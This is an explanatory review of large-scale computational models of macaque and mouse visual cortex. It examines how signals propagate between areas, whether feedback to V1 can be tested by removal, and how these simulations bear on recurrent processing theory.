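Signals in simulated networks tend either to die out or to grow without limit, and feedback makes it harder to avoid both. If each area in a long line passes 40% of its extra activity to the next, only 6.4% is left after three steps, but a modeller can fix this by raising the 40% towards 100%. If each area also passes 40% back to the area before it, the extra activity halves at every step. For example, if three neighbouring areas have 100, 50 and 25 units of extra activity, the middle one receives 40% of the other two's combined 125 units, which is 50.

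So feedback helps the signal a little, but it leaves the modeller little room to strengthen the connections. If each area passes more than about 50% of its activity to each neighbour, an area with two equally active neighbours receives more than its current activity, and activity grows uncontrollably along the whole line.

In *Inter-areal balanced amplification enhances signal propagation in a large-scale circuit model*, Joglekar, Mejias and colleagues (2017) found that the usable range of excitation between areas is narrow with real wiring. Their first network tracked average firing rates in 29 macaque areas, with connection strengths taken from tracing experiments. They gave V1 a 250-millisecond pulse and measured the response in area 24c, at the top of the hierarchy. When they set the excitation between areas to 34, in the model's units, the response in 24c was about 10,000 times weaker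 than in V1. At 36, firing in both areas grew exponentially. Without the feedback connections, stronger excitation carried the signal further, with no such sudden switch.

The 2018 Jülich model was already close to its runaway state, so its builders could not simply strengthen the path from V1 to V2. Inhibition probably also made it harder for activity to spread along this path. Spikes from V1 reach both excitatory and inhibitory neurons in V2, and the synapses onto the inhibitory ones are twice as strong. With random wiring, the inhibition triggered by a pulse reaches the same neurons the pulse excites and can cancel most of its effect.

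### Fifty matching clusters

Pronold and colleagues kept the model at its full size but divided each area into 50 equal clusters. A cluster runs through all the layers and contains both excitatory and inhibitory neurons. It also has a matching cluster in every area to which it connects. The modellers strengthened the synapses within each cluster and between matching clusters, and weakened all the others. If they multiply the synapses between excitatory neurons in the same or matching clusters by $J_+$, they multiply those between different clusters by

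$$J_- = \frac{Q - J_+}{Q - 1}$$

where $Q$ is the number of clusters. This keeps the average strength the same. With 50 clusters $J_+$ is 15 and $J_-$ is about 0.71. Connections that involve an inhibitory neuron get a milder treatment, with factors of 11.5 and 0.79. (The group also made the synapses between areas slightly stronger overall, especially those onto inhibitory neurons.)

A two-cluster example with invented numbers shows how this lets a signal through. Suppose V1 has clusters A and B, V2 has the matching clusters A′ and B′, and a pulse excites only A. Without clustering, each excitatory neuron in V2 receives 10 extra units of excitation from the pulse. But the pulse also excites V2's inhibitory neurons, which send each excitatory neuron 10 extra units of inhibition and cancel the added excitation.

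Now set $J_+$ to 1.5, which makes $J_-$ 0.5. The group's rule then gives factors of 1.375 and 0.625 for connections that involve inhibitory neurons. A′ receives 15 units of excitation and B′ receives 5. The inhibitory neurons of A′ are 1.375 times as active as before and those of B′ 0.625 times, and both act more strongly on their own cluster. Each group originally supplied 5 of the 10 units of inhibition, so the excitatory neurons in A′ now receive

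$$5 \times (1.375 \times 1.375 + 0.625 \times 0.625) \approx 11.4$$

units, and those in B′ receive about 8.6. The net effect is +3.6 in A′ and −3.6 in B′. V2's total activity has not changed, so the network is no closer to running away, but the pulse has arrived. The neurons in A′ can then excite one another and pass the signal on to the matching cluster in the next area.

There is good evidence for clustering within an area. Excitatory neurons form tightly connected groups more often than chance would predict. In mouse visual cortex, when an excitatory and an inhibitory neuron connect in both directions, a strong synapse in one direction tends to accompany a strong one in the other. The model's assumption that each cluster has one partner in every connected area is much bolder, and it creates 50 nearly separate channels from V1 to the frontal lobe. In a real brain, higher areas combine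 signals from many kinds of V1 neuron, as a face-selective cell must do. The model may carry signals so well partly because it processes them so little along the way.

### Up from V1 and down from the frontal eye field

When Pronold and colleagues gave the same pulse to a single V1 cluster, its partner cluster in V2 responded clearly and almost at once. The response varied less between trials than in the old model. V1's other 49 clusters fired slightly less than usual, the same kind of suppression as in the example.

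The signal then reached every other area except MDP, a parietal area that receives no connections from the rest of the model. Early visual areas and the dorsal pathway, which runs towards the parietal lobe, responded first. The ventral pathway, which runs into the temporal lobe, responded next, along with areas that combine input from several senses. The frontal areas responded last. More distant areas generally responded later and more weakly. Judging by the scales on the published plots, firing peaked at about 90 spikes per second in the stimulated V1 cluster, nearly 50 in V2, and only 5 or 6 in the two frontal areas.

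In a separate simulation, the group gave the pulse to one cluster in the frontal eye field. This time activity spread in roughly the opposite order and reached V1 last. In the plots, activity appears to peak at about 85 spikes per second in the frontal eye field and about 4 in V1.

To compare the timing with recordings from monkeys, Pronold and colleagues looked for runs of spikes too dense to be likely by chance, given each neuron's average rate. They counted neurons that responded in at least 60% of trials, and took an area's latency to be the time by which half of those in the cluster had fired. The model has no eye or thalamus, so they subtracted V1's latency from the recorded latencies. The model matched the recordings in V2, V4 and TF, an area in the temporal lobe, and in the average of two other temporal areas. But its signal took too long to reach V3, MT (which specialises in motion),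 the frontal eye field and several other areas.

The match in TF is less secure than the one in V2 or V4. In TF and four other areas, the usual statistical threshold missed most of the responses, so the group relaxed it from 1% to 5%. The modellers suspect that the signal needs a shortcut to the late areas through the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus that connects with most of the visual cortex but is missing from the model. This is plausible, but they haven't yet simulated it. In Joglekar and colleagues' spiking network, by contrast, dorsal visual areas responded somewhat earlier than in anaesthetised monkeys.

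In real cortex, a stimulus also makes neurons fire more consistently across trials. Researchers measure this with the Fano factor, the variance of a neuron's spike count across trials divided by its mean. In recordings, it drops soon after the stimulus appears and then slowly rises again. In the clustered model, it dropped more gradually in response to a 400-millisecond pulse, and in V1 and V4 it then stayed low until the pulse ended. In the old model, the Fano factor rose sharply in V1 and did not change in the other areas.

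Competition between clusters probably explains the drop. At rest, different clusters become active at different times, so trials differ, but a pulse favours the same cluster on every trial. The neuron model may explain the missing rise. Real neurons often respond less to sustained input, and Pronold and colleagues suggest adding this adaptation.

### Better in most areas, flatter in V1

The preprint also compares the model's resting activity with recordings from awake monkeys that were free to open or close their eyes. This improves on the earlier comparisons, which used recordings from lightly anaesthetised animals only. The new data cover V1, V4, the frontal eye field, 7a and DP, but they come from one monkey per dataset and only from certain layers.

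Overall, the clustered model fitted better than the old one everywhere except layers 2/3 of V4. The gain came mainly from a closer match to how irregularly neurons fired, and it was largest in 7a and DP, where the old model had been furthest off. On a second measure of irregularity, which compares each interval between spikes with the next, the fit improved in those two areas, got worse in V4 and hardly changed in the others. The fit to the distribution of firing rates hardly changed except in V4, where it got worse.

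In V1, the clustered model fits the recording made under anaesthesia less well than the old model did. The old model's power spectrum resembled that of the recording, including its slow fluctuations. The clustered model's spectrum is almost flat, because bursts no longer sweep across whole populations. The difference between the simulated and recorded distributions of firing rates also grew, from 0.09 to 0.26 on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means completely separate.

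Pronold and colleagues suggest that the clustered model may be closer to an awake brain, since the anaesthetic ketamine increases power at low frequencies. They offer this only as a partial explanation, and note that ketamine also reduces power in one middle band. Comparing the model's spectrum with their recording from an awake monkey's V1 would test the suggestion, but they compare it only with the recording made under anaesthesia. Until someone makes the awake comparison, the flat spectrum could equally mean that clustering removed the bursts without producing realistic activity instead.

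### The return to V1

The simulation with the frontal eye field shows that the model's feedback pathways can carry a signal down to V1. This is not enough for the second of the five tests, which requires a stimulus to V1 itself to set off the returning activity.

Some such activity must occur in the clustered model, because the higher areas responded when V1 received the pulse and their connections back to V1 were intact. Extra spikes must therefore have returned to V1, but Pronold and colleagues did not measure their effect. The pulse was still driving V1 directly at 100 milliseconds, when a late response might appear, and V1's firing rate combines that drive with local recurrence and feedback. The preprint reports no test with the feedback removed, and it leaves the interaction of signals going up and down to future studies.

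The run that stimulated the frontal eye field can't replace the missing measurement either. In that run, the pulse drove the frontal eye field to about 85 spikes per second, which raised V1 to a peak of about 4. When the signal started in V1, the frontal eye field reached only about 5, so its feedback to V1 was probably much weaker. Feedback from V2 and other nearby areas could matter far more, because they responded strongly and their spikes travel a shorter distance.

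Two simulations would be enough to find out. In the first, V1 would receive a shorter pulse, say 50 milliseconds, so that the stimulus ends before the late response begins. The second would be the same, but with all the connections from higher areas to V1 cut and replaced with random spikes at the rate those areas send at rest, so that V1 keeps its ordinary input.

The clustered model takes seven hours to build on six nodes of a supercomputer, and about four minutes to simulate each second of activity. A hundred one-second trials would take around 14 hours, including the build. If V1's late response shrank while its early response stayed the same, the model would pass the third of the five tests.

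It would still fail the fourth test. The clusters make V1 less uniform, but none of them represents an orientation or a place in the visual field. One could label cluster 1 a figure and cluster 2 its background, but their signals would travel up and back in nearly separate channels. These channels affect each other mainly through general suppression, which would be the same whatever the clusters represented.

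The work had apparently not appeared in a journal by late 2025, since *Building on models* (Plesser, Davison and colleagues, 2025), a review co-written by one of the model's builders, still cites it as a preprint. The review describes signals in the clustered version as much more robust in both directions, but adds no new experiment on the return to V1. The human model that Pronold and colleagues published later in 2024 is a separate network. They used it to follow the effects of a single extra spike, which is useful for studying stability but very different from presenting a visual stimulus.

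### A removal test in a smaller network

Joglekar and colleagues had already run a simulation with the feedback removed. They followed their firing-rate network with a spiking network of the same 29 areas, with 1,600 excitatory and 400 inhibitory neurons in each, 58,000 in all. Pronold and colleagues point out that an area in this network is about as large as one cluster in their own model. Joglekar's network has no layers, and any two neurons that can connect do so with the same 10% probability.

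Joglekar and colleagues used a different remedy for fading signals, which they call global balanced amplification. They strengthened the excitation between areas and, to keep the network stable, also strengthened the inhibition that excitatory neurons receive within each area. A signal arriving from another area then causes a brief surge of activity before local inhibition suppresses it. In the firing-rate network, raising the excitation between areas by about half and the local inhibition by just over a quarter improved transmission from V1 to area 24c about a hundredfold.

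In the spiking network, a 150-millisecond pulse to V1 reached about 16 areas, including several in the prefrontal cortex. A weak pulse activated only early visual areas, a stronger one reached the temporal and then the parietal lobe, and the prefrontal areas responded together once the input was strong enough.

When Joglekar and colleagues deleted all the feedback connections, even a strong pulse no longer reached the prefrontal areas, and activity stayed mostly in the early visual areas and the ventral pathway. Feedback evidently helped the signal travel up the hierarchy, because areas along the route excited one another. But the deletion also removed about half of the connections between areas, and all the removed connections were excitatory. No simulation compensated for the lost excitation, so it is hard to know how much of the effect came from breaking the loops between areas and how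 much from a general shortage of excitation.

The result is also not quite the removal test that recurrent processing theory requires. Joglekar and colleagues report the peak activity in each lobe. In V1, that peak mainly reflects the pulse, so we cannot tell from it whether the later part of the response depended on feedback.

They chose this measure with another theory in mind, which holds that conscious perception requires activity to "ignite" across the parietal and frontal lobes once a stimulus is strong enough. They liken the run without feedback to preconscious processing, that theory's term for the processing of a strong but unattended stimulus. In Lamme's terms, a run without feedback would contain only the feedforward sweep and whatever loops remain within areas. A pulse of medium strength in the intact network is more interesting for his theory, because it activates visual areas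 in the occipital and temporal lobes but leaves the frontal lobe quiet. If feedback changed V1's late response to such a pulse, the model would show the interaction that Lamme, unlike his opponents, thinks is sufficient for experience.

Lima, Shimoura and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Inter-areal Balanced Amplification Enhances Signal Propagation in a Large-Scale Circuit Model*, rebuilt the network in the simulator the Jülich group uses. They reproduced the main findings on how signals travel, and their results for the 150-millisecond pulse matched the originals almost exactly. They did not repeat the runs without feedback.

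They did find a weakness in a second set of runs, in which stronger connections and a very brief pulse made neurons fire in synchrony. The outcome depended on the random seed, the number that sets a simulation's random choices. With some seeds the signal stopped early, and with others several high-level areas went into activity resembling an epileptic seizure. The original code had used a fixed seed, and its outcome also varied when the seed was changed. Joglekar and colleagues' remedy widens the gap between fading and runaway activity, but the gap is still narrow, at least in the synchronous runs.

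According to *A hierarchy of time constants and reliable signal propagation*, a study of marmoset cortex, global balanced amplification carries signals with much less loss but removes the usual gradient of timescales between areas. In real cortex, higher areas tend to stay active longer than early ones. Losing that difference could affect a late response in V1, which depends on how long higher areas keep sending spikes back.

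The speed of the synapses may also matter. In the clustered model, the current from a spike fades with a time constant of half a millisecond, and in Joglekar and colleagues' spiking network each spike acts instantly, so any lasting response would have to come from neurons that keep exciting one another. Joglekar and colleagues propose adding NMDA receptors, which act much more slowly and may be more common where feedback arrives. They cite recordings from macaque V1 that Lamme helped to make. Small simulations with such slow feedback have reproduced the late, sustained activity seen in experiments, according to Klatzmann (2025), but earlier large models based on real connectivity data had not.

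## The Allen Institute's model of mouse primary visual cortex

The Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle has built a model of mouse V1 that takes images and films as input. Billeh and colleagues published it in 2020. Its V1 neurons have positions, receptive fields and preferred orientations, all of which the Jülich models lack. But V1 is its only cortical area, so any feedback from higher areas has to come from outside the simulation.

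### A cylinder of cortex that can see films

The model has 230,924 neurons in a cylinder with a radius of 845 micrometres and a depth of 860 micrometres, the thickness of mouse V1. *Uncovering circuit mechanisms of current sinks and sources with biophysical simulations* (Rimehaug et al., 2023) takes the radius of mouse V1 to be roughly 800 micrometres, so the cylinder is about as wide as the whole area. The 51,978 neurons in the central core are biophysically detailed. A surrounding ring of 178,946 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons gives cells near the edge of the core neighbours to connect with.

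The neurons belong to 17 classes. Layers 2/3, 4, 5 and 6 each have one excitatory class and three inhibitory ones, named after the marker genes Pvalb, Sst and Htr3a. Layer 1 has only Htr3a cells. Sst cells are the somatostatin cells that Kirchberger and colleagues studied. They also studied VIP cells, which the model includes in the broader Htr3a class.

The model also has a version made entirely of point neurons, which have no shape. According to the Allen Institute, each neuron in one version has an exact counterpart in the other, with the same position, inputs and targets. The point neurons come in 111 types, each fitted to recordings from a real cell, and they have a voltage and slow currents that follow each spike. This version takes far less computation to run than the detailed one, which needs about 90 minutes on 384 processor cores to simulate one second of activity.

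*A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex* (Chen, Scherr and Maass, 2022) explains how the modellers decided which neurons to connect. They started with a base probability for each pair of neuron classes, taken from experiments on neurons no more than 75 micrometres apart horizontally, though some pairs had no data. They then multiplied this by a factor that decays with the horizontal distance between the two cells, so most connections are short. The model's V1 therefore has dense local recurrence with a realistic layout, unlike the Jülich patches.

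In the detailed version, the modellers also had to choose where on a neuron each synapse sits. Pvalb cells contact excitatory neurons on the cell body or within 50 micrometres of it, while Sst cells contact them only further out. Excitatory synapses onto excitatory neurons are not placed on the cell body.

Visual input arrives through a simulated lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the part of the thalamus that passes signals from the eye to V1. The simulated LGN consists of 17,400 filters, each of which turns the changing brightness in a small part of the film into a firing rate. V1 neurons become selective for direction by combining thalamic inputs that differ in position and timing, according to *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* (Ito, Haufler and colleagues, 2026). For example, a neuron might receive sustained input from one spot and brief input from another spot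 to the right. A bar moving right triggers the sustained input first, and the brief input arrives while the sustained input continues, so the two add up. If the bar moves left, the brief input comes first and ends before the sustained input begins, so they don't add up.

A single source of random spikes, firing 1,000 times a second, replaces everything else in the brain. It does not respond to the stimulus.

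The 2020 model reproduced the firing rates of V1 neurons in response to drifting gratings, along with their selectivity for orientation and direction. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the builders had adjusted the strengths of the local synapses until the model showed the right selectivity. Results with other stimuli were mixed. When the screen suddenly turned white, the simulated V1 began to respond 20 to 30 milliseconds later than a real V1.

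### Sinks and sources

Rimehaug and colleagues tested the model against a second kind of measurement, which records electric currents as well as spikes. When an excitatory synapse opens, positive ions flow into the neuron there. Charge cannot accumulate inside the cell, so an equal current must flow out elsewhere along it. Places where current enters cells are called sinks, and places where it leaves are called sources. Current source density maps the sinks and sources at each depth of the cortex over time.

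Researchers estimate this map from the slow voltage changes at a row of electrodes. The simplest estimate compares each electrode with its two neighbours:

$$\text{CSD}(z) \approx -\sigma\,\frac{\phi(z+h) - 2\phi(z) + \phi(z-h)}{h^2}$$

where $\phi(z)$ is the voltage at depth $z$, $h$ is the distance between electrodes and $\sigma$ is the conductivity of the tissue. If three neighbouring electrodes read −0.1, −0.3 and −0.1 millivolts, the top of the fraction is 0.4 and the result is negative, which means a sink at the middle electrode. Rimehaug and colleagues used a refined version that allows for the limited width of the active tissue.

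The map shows where current flows but not what causes it. A source may be current leaving the cell to balance the inflow at an excitatory synapse further along it, or it may be current through an inhibitory synapse. In a detailed simulation, the modeller can tell the two apart by switching off one kind of synapse at a time. The point-neuron version of the model cannot be used for this, because its neurons have no shape and so no separate places for current to enter and leave.

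The recordings came from 58 awake mice that each saw a white screen for 250 milliseconds, 75 times. Rimehaug and colleagues excluded five mice with no readable voltage recordings from V1 and nine whose exact probe position they could not establish. Most of the remaining 44 showed a similar sequence. A brief sink appeared in layer 4 about 40 milliseconds after the flash. At about 50 milliseconds, a lasting sink began in layers 5 and 6. At about 60 milliseconds, another lasting sink began in layers 1 and 2/3, while a lasting source covered layer 4 and parts of the adjacent layers.

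They summarised this sequence with the first principal component of the 44 maps, the weighted combination that captures the most variance (here, half). To score a simulation, they calculated how far its sinks and sources would have to move, in depth and time, to match this typical map. The scores are scaled so that the least typical mouse has a score of 1, and 39 of the 44 mice scored below 0.5.

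Rimehaug and colleagues corrected the 2020 model's late start by replacing its simulated thalamic input with spikes recorded from the LGN of mice, but it still scored 1.84. It produced a strong sink in the deep layers, but the early sink in layer 4 and the later pattern above it were missing or too weak. All its populations also fired too fast.

Changing the strengths of the local synapses brought the firing rates within the range of the individual mice, but the currents improved only to 1.26, still worse than any mouse's. By contrast, when Rimehaug and colleagues moved all the excitatory synapses on layer 4 excitatory cells to the lower (basal) dendrites, those cells' contribution to the current map roughly doubled and changed shape, but they fired at almost the same rate. A model can therefore match V1's spikes even if its synapses are in the wrong places on its cells.

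### Feedback from recorded spikes

The missing currents in the upper layers suggested missing feedback. In mice, axons from higher visual areas end largely on the upper dendrites of pyramidal cells, and firing in several of these areas peaks about 60 milliseconds after the flash, when the late pattern begins. Rimehaug and colleagues added feedback from LM because it has the densest connections to V1 and the best data.

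Rimehaug and colleagues took the timing of the feedback from recordings of LM in real mice instead of simulating LM. The same set of experiments had recorded 1,823 suitable LM neurons in 42 mice that saw the flash. The researchers drew spikes at random from this pool, combined them into one spike train, and sent that same train to every V1 neuron meant to receive feedback.

The synapses went to three sets of cells:

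- On excitatory neurons in layer 2/3, they went on the apical dendrites, which point towards the surface, within 150 micrometres of the cell body.
- On excitatory neurons in layer 5, they went on the tuft at the far end of the apical dendrite, more than 300 micrometres from the cell body, and on the basal dendrites close to it.
- On Pvalb and Sst cells in both layers, they went on the cell body and basal dendrites.

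With this input the model scored 0.41, well within the range of the mice. Its firing rates also stayed within range, apart from slightly unusual peak rates in layer 2/3. This was the first version to match both kinds of recording.

Feedback was not the only change behind the improvement from 1.26 to 0.41. In the same step, Rimehaug and colleagues weakened the random background input to the cells that received feedback, because that input had partly stood in for LM. They also adjusted some inhibition and moved excitatory synapses on layer 6 cells closer to the cell body to shrink the oversized sink in the deep layers. They tuned all this by hand, since an automatic search would have taken thousands of computationally demanding runs, and they say that other settings would probably fit equally well. So nobody has ruled out that a V1 model without feedback could match the currents.

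Their runs with single inputs are more convincing. When they cut the local connections and left only the thalamic input on, the model produced the early sink in layer 4 and a weaker version of the deep one, but nothing like the late pattern above. With only the LM input on, it produced a sink in layers 1 and 2/3 and a source in layer 4. When they ran the complete model but switched the feedback off at 60 milliseconds, a sink replaced the lasting source in layer 4, and the sink in layer 2/3 faded after about 70 milliseconds. Experimenters could check this result by silencing LM with light at the same moment.

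This comes close to the removal test that recurrent processing theory calls for, but the result concerns currents, whereas Lamme's evidence from monkeys concerns the firing rates of V1 neurons. Part of the sink in the upper layers is the current entering through the feedback synapses, so that part must disappear when the feedback is removed. The rest depends on how the cells react. When Rimehaug and colleagues removed the ion channels from the cell bodies, the sink disappeared or a source hid it. V1's firing in the model already matched the mouse recordings before the feedback was added, and afterwards the match was slightly worse on some measures. For example, the correlation between the simulated and recorded time courses in layer 2/3 fell from 0.49 to 0.36.

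Feedback may still affect firing in a real V1. The recorded mice had working feedback, and the modellers adjusted the local synapses until the model V1 fired at the same rates without it. Those adjustments may have made up for the missing feedback.

In *Uncovering population contributions to the extracellular potential in the mouse visual system*, Rimehaug, Dale and colleagues (2024) developed a method for splitting recorded currents into parts due to the thalamus, V1 itself and LM. They tested it on data simulated with the same version of the model, where the right answer is known, and it separated the three sources better than two standard statistical methods did. When they applied it to a real mouse, the part assigned to feedback had the depth and timing expected from the model and the anatomy. This gives the 2023 result some support from outside the simulation, although only from one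 animal and with a method validated on the same model.

### Why a recording of LM is not a loop

In the run with only LM input, the simulated V1 received no visual signal, yet feedback spikes still arrived on schedule and produced the upper-layer sink that normally follows a flash. This could not happen in a closed loop, because LM would have had nothing from V1 to respond to. The model's feedback is supplied from outside and does not depend on the simulated V1's activity.

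This is harmless for many purposes. If the question is which synapses cause a sink in layer 2/3, it doesn't matter whether the spikes come from a file or from simulated neurons, and recorded spikes may even be more accurate. But recurrent processing theory requires the areas to affect each other, and the 2023 simulation includes only LM's effect on V1. V1's effect on LM occurred in the 42 mice that were recorded, before anyone ran the model.

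If a mask shown soon after the flash cut short V1's response in a mouse, LM would receive a different signal and send back a different one. In the model, LM's spikes would stay the same unless someone recorded them again with the mask. The experimenter, not the model, would therefore supply the effect of masking on the loop, which matters so much to Lamme's argument. Any new image would also require new recordings from LM.

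Sending the same spike train to every cell also removes spatial pattern. This is a reasonable simplification for a full-screen flash, but not for a figure on a background, where the feedback to the two regions has to differ. Fişek and colleagues mapped LM's influence on V1 and found that its effect depends strongly on location. Their experiments also suggest that active dendrites are part of the mechanism, whereas the model's dendrites are passive, with ion channels only at the cell body.

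Real feedback is selective at an even finer scale. *Laminar-specific cortico-cortical loops in mouse visual cortex* reports that connections between areas preferentially form direct excitatory loops, in which a neuron receives input from the cells it drives. In layer 5, the stronger connections onto neurons in these loops were mostly on the apical tufts, one of the places where Rimehaug and colleagues put their LM synapses. A replayed spike train can reach the right part of the dendrite, but to form loops the model needs a second simulated area that its V1 neurons can drive, which later work has begun to add.

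### Five tasks with local recurrence alone

The model without any feedback can still do a good deal. Chen and colleagues took the core of the point-neuron twin and trained it to perform five visual tasks:

- judging whether a drifting grating is tilted slightly more or less than 45 degrees
- recognising handwritten digits
- detecting that a natural image differs from the one before it
- detecting the same for a static grating
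- deciding whether more of seven brief cues appeared on the left or the right.

Chen and colleagues chose a group of 30 excitatory neurons in layer 5 for each possible answer, and the group that fired most determined the network's answer. In tasks with a single group, its firing rate had to cross a threshold. With its original synapses, the model performed at chance, which averages 42% over the five tasks. They then trained the synapses within V1 and those from the LGN using gradient descent, the standard method for training artificial neural networks, which repeatedly changes each synapse a little in whichever direction reduces the error. Training didn't add or delete connections or turn any excitatory synapse into an inhibitory one.

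After training, the model's average accuracy was 94.28%. Mice score between about 60% and 85% on similar versions of four of the tasks, though those versions have longer delays. The model's neurons still fired at a realistic rate of about 4 spikes per second. When Chen and colleagues made the noise in the network ten times stronger than usual, accuracy was still 84.53%.

Three of the tasks need memory. In the change-detection tasks, a grey screen separates the images for 200 milliseconds, so the network has to retain information about the first image until the second appears. In the cue task, the network has to keep its tally for 250 milliseconds after the last cue. It got 99.32% of these trials right. The model has no higher area to send signals back to V1, so the information must have persisted in V1's local loops or in the slow currents that follow each spike.

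Activity in V1 can outlast the stimulus and carry useful information about it without feedback from other areas. A late response in a simulated or real V1 is therefore not enough to show that higher areas are involved, and only removing those areas can show whether they are. Chen and colleagues didn't run a version without local connections, so we don't know how much of the model's performance depends on recurrence. Their five comparison networks were all recurrent. The one with random wiring in place of V1's layers and short connections learned much more slowly and ended up less accurate.

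*Modeling circuit mechanisms of opposing cortical responses to visual flow perturbations* (2024) gives another case in which local circuits produce an effect that researchers often explain with signals from higher brain areas. When the movement of a scene suddenly changes, some V1 neurons become more active and others less. A common explanation is that V1 compares visual input with a prediction sent from elsewhere in the brain. In the Allen model, which receives no predictions, neurons excited by the movement activated Pvalb cells in layer 2/3, which suppressed the other group.

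None of this brings the model closer to the interaction between areas that Lamme's theory emphasises, and whether local recurrence could be enough for experience is a separate dispute. Chen and colleagues mention two weaknesses, a short working memory and a limited ability to combine features from different parts of an image, and expect connecting the model to higher areas to fix both. Separating a figure from its background requires combining features in this way. Nobody trained the network on the orientation-defined squares from the monkey experiments, although its input stage could represent them. If it learned to find such squares, researchers could measure how much figure-ground modulation V1's own connections can generate.

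### The 2026 version

Ito and colleagues published a new model of mouse V1 in a 2026 preprint, and the Allen Institute's *Differentiable Biorealistic V1 Model Resources* links to the code and data. The model is a rebuild from newer measurements, with about 67,000 point neurons in 19 classes and roughly 24 million connections. Much of the wiring data comes from electron microscopy of a block of brain, imaged finely enough to count individual synapses. VIP cells now have their own classes, so the model includes all the main cell types that Kirchberger and colleagues found to be involved in figure-ground modulation in mice.

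The wiring also depends more closely on what the neurons respond to. Excitatory cells that prefer similar orientations connect more often, because the modellers multiply the connection probability by

$$\frac{2}{1+\beta}\left(1 - (1-\beta)\,\frac{\Delta\phi}{90^\circ}\right)$$

where $\Delta\phi$ is the difference between the two preferred orientations and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. If $\beta$ were 0.5, for instance, two cells with the same preference would be 1.33 times as likely to connect as the average pair, and two cells with perpendicular preferences 0.67 times as likely.

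Ito and colleagues adjusted the network's local and background synapses until its activity resembled recordings from mice viewing drifting gratings or a grey screen. They did not train it on tasks. The targets were the distribution of firing rates in each cell type, the selectivity for orientation and direction, and how much neurons fire together. Another training term kept synaptic strengths close to the measured range. Training took about six and a half hours on one graphics processor, and the finished network runs faster than real time.

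The typical match between simulated and recorded firing rates during gratings rose from 0.21 to 0.70, on a scale where 1 means identical distributions. The match for natural images rose from 0.24 to 0.65, even though the network's training included no photographs. The network also reproduced a known effect in which upper-layer somatostatin and VIP cells respond in opposite ways as a grating's contrast changes. These results are better evidence for the model than the 2020 match to gratings, because nobody had tuned the network to produce them.

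Matching recorded activity still leaves the circuit uncertain. When Ito and colleagues trained ten networks without the limits on synaptic strength, the networks matched the recorded firing about as well as those trained with the limits (0.73 for peak rates, against 0.70), but the pattern of strong and weak synapses was different. For example, connections among layer 2/3 excitatory cells were no longer stronger between cells with similar preferred directions, but were stronger between cells with dissimilar orientations.

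The 2026 model has no feedback from higher visual areas. Each V1 neuron receives random spikes from four background units, which represent the whole brain beyond V1 and the LGN and do not respond to the image. But the mice whose activity the model was trained to match had intact higher areas, so the training had to reproduce any contribution from those areas through the local synapses and the strength of the background. Anyone who attaches a simulated LM to this network will probably have to retune both, as Rimehaug and colleagues did when they added recorded LM spikes and cut the background synapses on the affected cells to between a fifth and a half of their former strength.

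## Rodent models that join two or more areas in a loop

Several rodent models include a second or third area that the first one drives and that can send signals back. The most detailed has a little over 400,000 neurons, far fewer than the Jülich models, and another has no individual neurons. But their closed loops allow a full removal test, which the Allen Institute's single-area model does not. Experimenters have done something close to this test in living mice, so the models can be compared with a biological result.

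### Silencing V1 and LM in turn

Javadzadeh and Hofer (2022), in *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, recorded from V1 and LM at the same time, at sites that respond to the same part of the visual field. The mice saw a grating for half a second, tilted 45 degrees to one side or the other, and could earn a reward by licking a spout for one of the two tilts. On some trials, Javadzadeh and Hofer silenced one of the areas for 150 milliseconds by shining light on it to activate its Pvalb inhibitory cells. They started the silencing at eight different times, about 65 milliseconds apart, so they could follow each area's influence on the other throughout the stimulus.

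Silencing V1 lowered the firing of LM neurons by a median of 33%, as one would expect if V1 supplies much of LM's input. Silencing LM changed the firing of 47% of V1 neurons in at least one of the eight windows, but some fired more and others less, and the median change was an increase of only 4%. Javadzadeh and Hofer found no property of a V1 neuron, such as its depth, receptive field or preferred grating, that predicted how it reacted.

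V1 nevertheless lost information about which grating the mouse saw. A decoder that guesses the grating by weighing the firing of all the recorded V1 neurons did worse when LM was silent early in the response. A made-up example shows how this can happen without a change in the average firing rate. Suppose two V1 neurons fire 12 times a second for the left-tilted grating and 8 times for the right-tilted one, and two others do the opposite. The average is 10 for either grating. If silencing LM makes all four neurons fire 10 times a second for both gratings, the average stays the same, but the decoder can no longer tell the gratings apart.

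This complicates the third of the five tests, which looks for a smaller late response once the feedback is gone. A model that copied the mouse accurately might fail it, at least with gratings. The test suits figure-ground displays better, because Kirchberger and colleagues found that silencing the higher areas reduced V1's extra firing with those displays. With other stimuli, a removal test should also compare the pattern of firing across neurons.

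The experiment is less informative about timing. The decoder did significantly worse only when silencing of LM began in the first 100 milliseconds after the grating appeared. But each silencing lasted 150 milliseconds, so the feedback that mattered may have arrived before or after 100 milliseconds, when the figure signal appears in monkeys.

LM's influence also moved quickly from one set of V1 neurons to another. Javadzadeh and Hofer treated the firing rates of all the recorded neurons as the coordinates of a point, and worked out in which direction silencing LM shifted that point. They compared the directions $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ from two different windows with the cosine of the angle between them:

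$$\cos\theta = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{|\mathbf{a}|\,|\mathbf{b}|}$$

If silencing LM lowers neuron A's rate by 4 spikes per second and, a moment later, lowers neuron B's by 4 instead, the two effects are equally large, but the cosine similarity between them is 0. The similarity decayed with a time constant of 121 milliseconds when the mice saw the unrewarded grating and about 15 milliseconds (95% confidence interval 0 to 46) when they saw the rewarded one. At those rates, the similarity after 65 milliseconds would be 58% of its starting value for the unrewarded grating and about 1% for the rewarded one. V1's own pattern of activity changed far more slowly, so the rapid shifts in the effect of silencing LM do not simply follow V1's activity.

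A prepared stream of feedback with one fixed pattern of targets could not reproduce these shifts. It is not known whether a closed loop could, because Javadzadeh and Hofer do not know what causes them. Their method also measures LM's total influence on V1, including any that passes through the thalamus, whereas a simulation can delete the direct connections and leave the indirect routes intact.

### V1 joined to LM or AL

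The obvious model for repeating this experiment is a 2026 extension of the Allen Institute's V1 model, which adds a column of LM neurons connected to V1 in both directions. The new LM gets its visual signal from the simulated V1, whereas Rimehaug and colleagues used recorded feedback.

Few details of the extended model are public. Its builders have used it to study four general properties of the network:

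- how long activity persists
- how close the network is to the point at which activity stops dying out and starts to spread
- how wide a range of input strengths it can respond to
- how activity is coordinated across space.

They related these properties to particular parts of the circuit and found that all four vary together, which suggests they reflect a single underlying state. This is useful because the macaque models lost their signals or developed runaway activity when they were in the wrong state. But it does not show whether V1's late response depends on LM.

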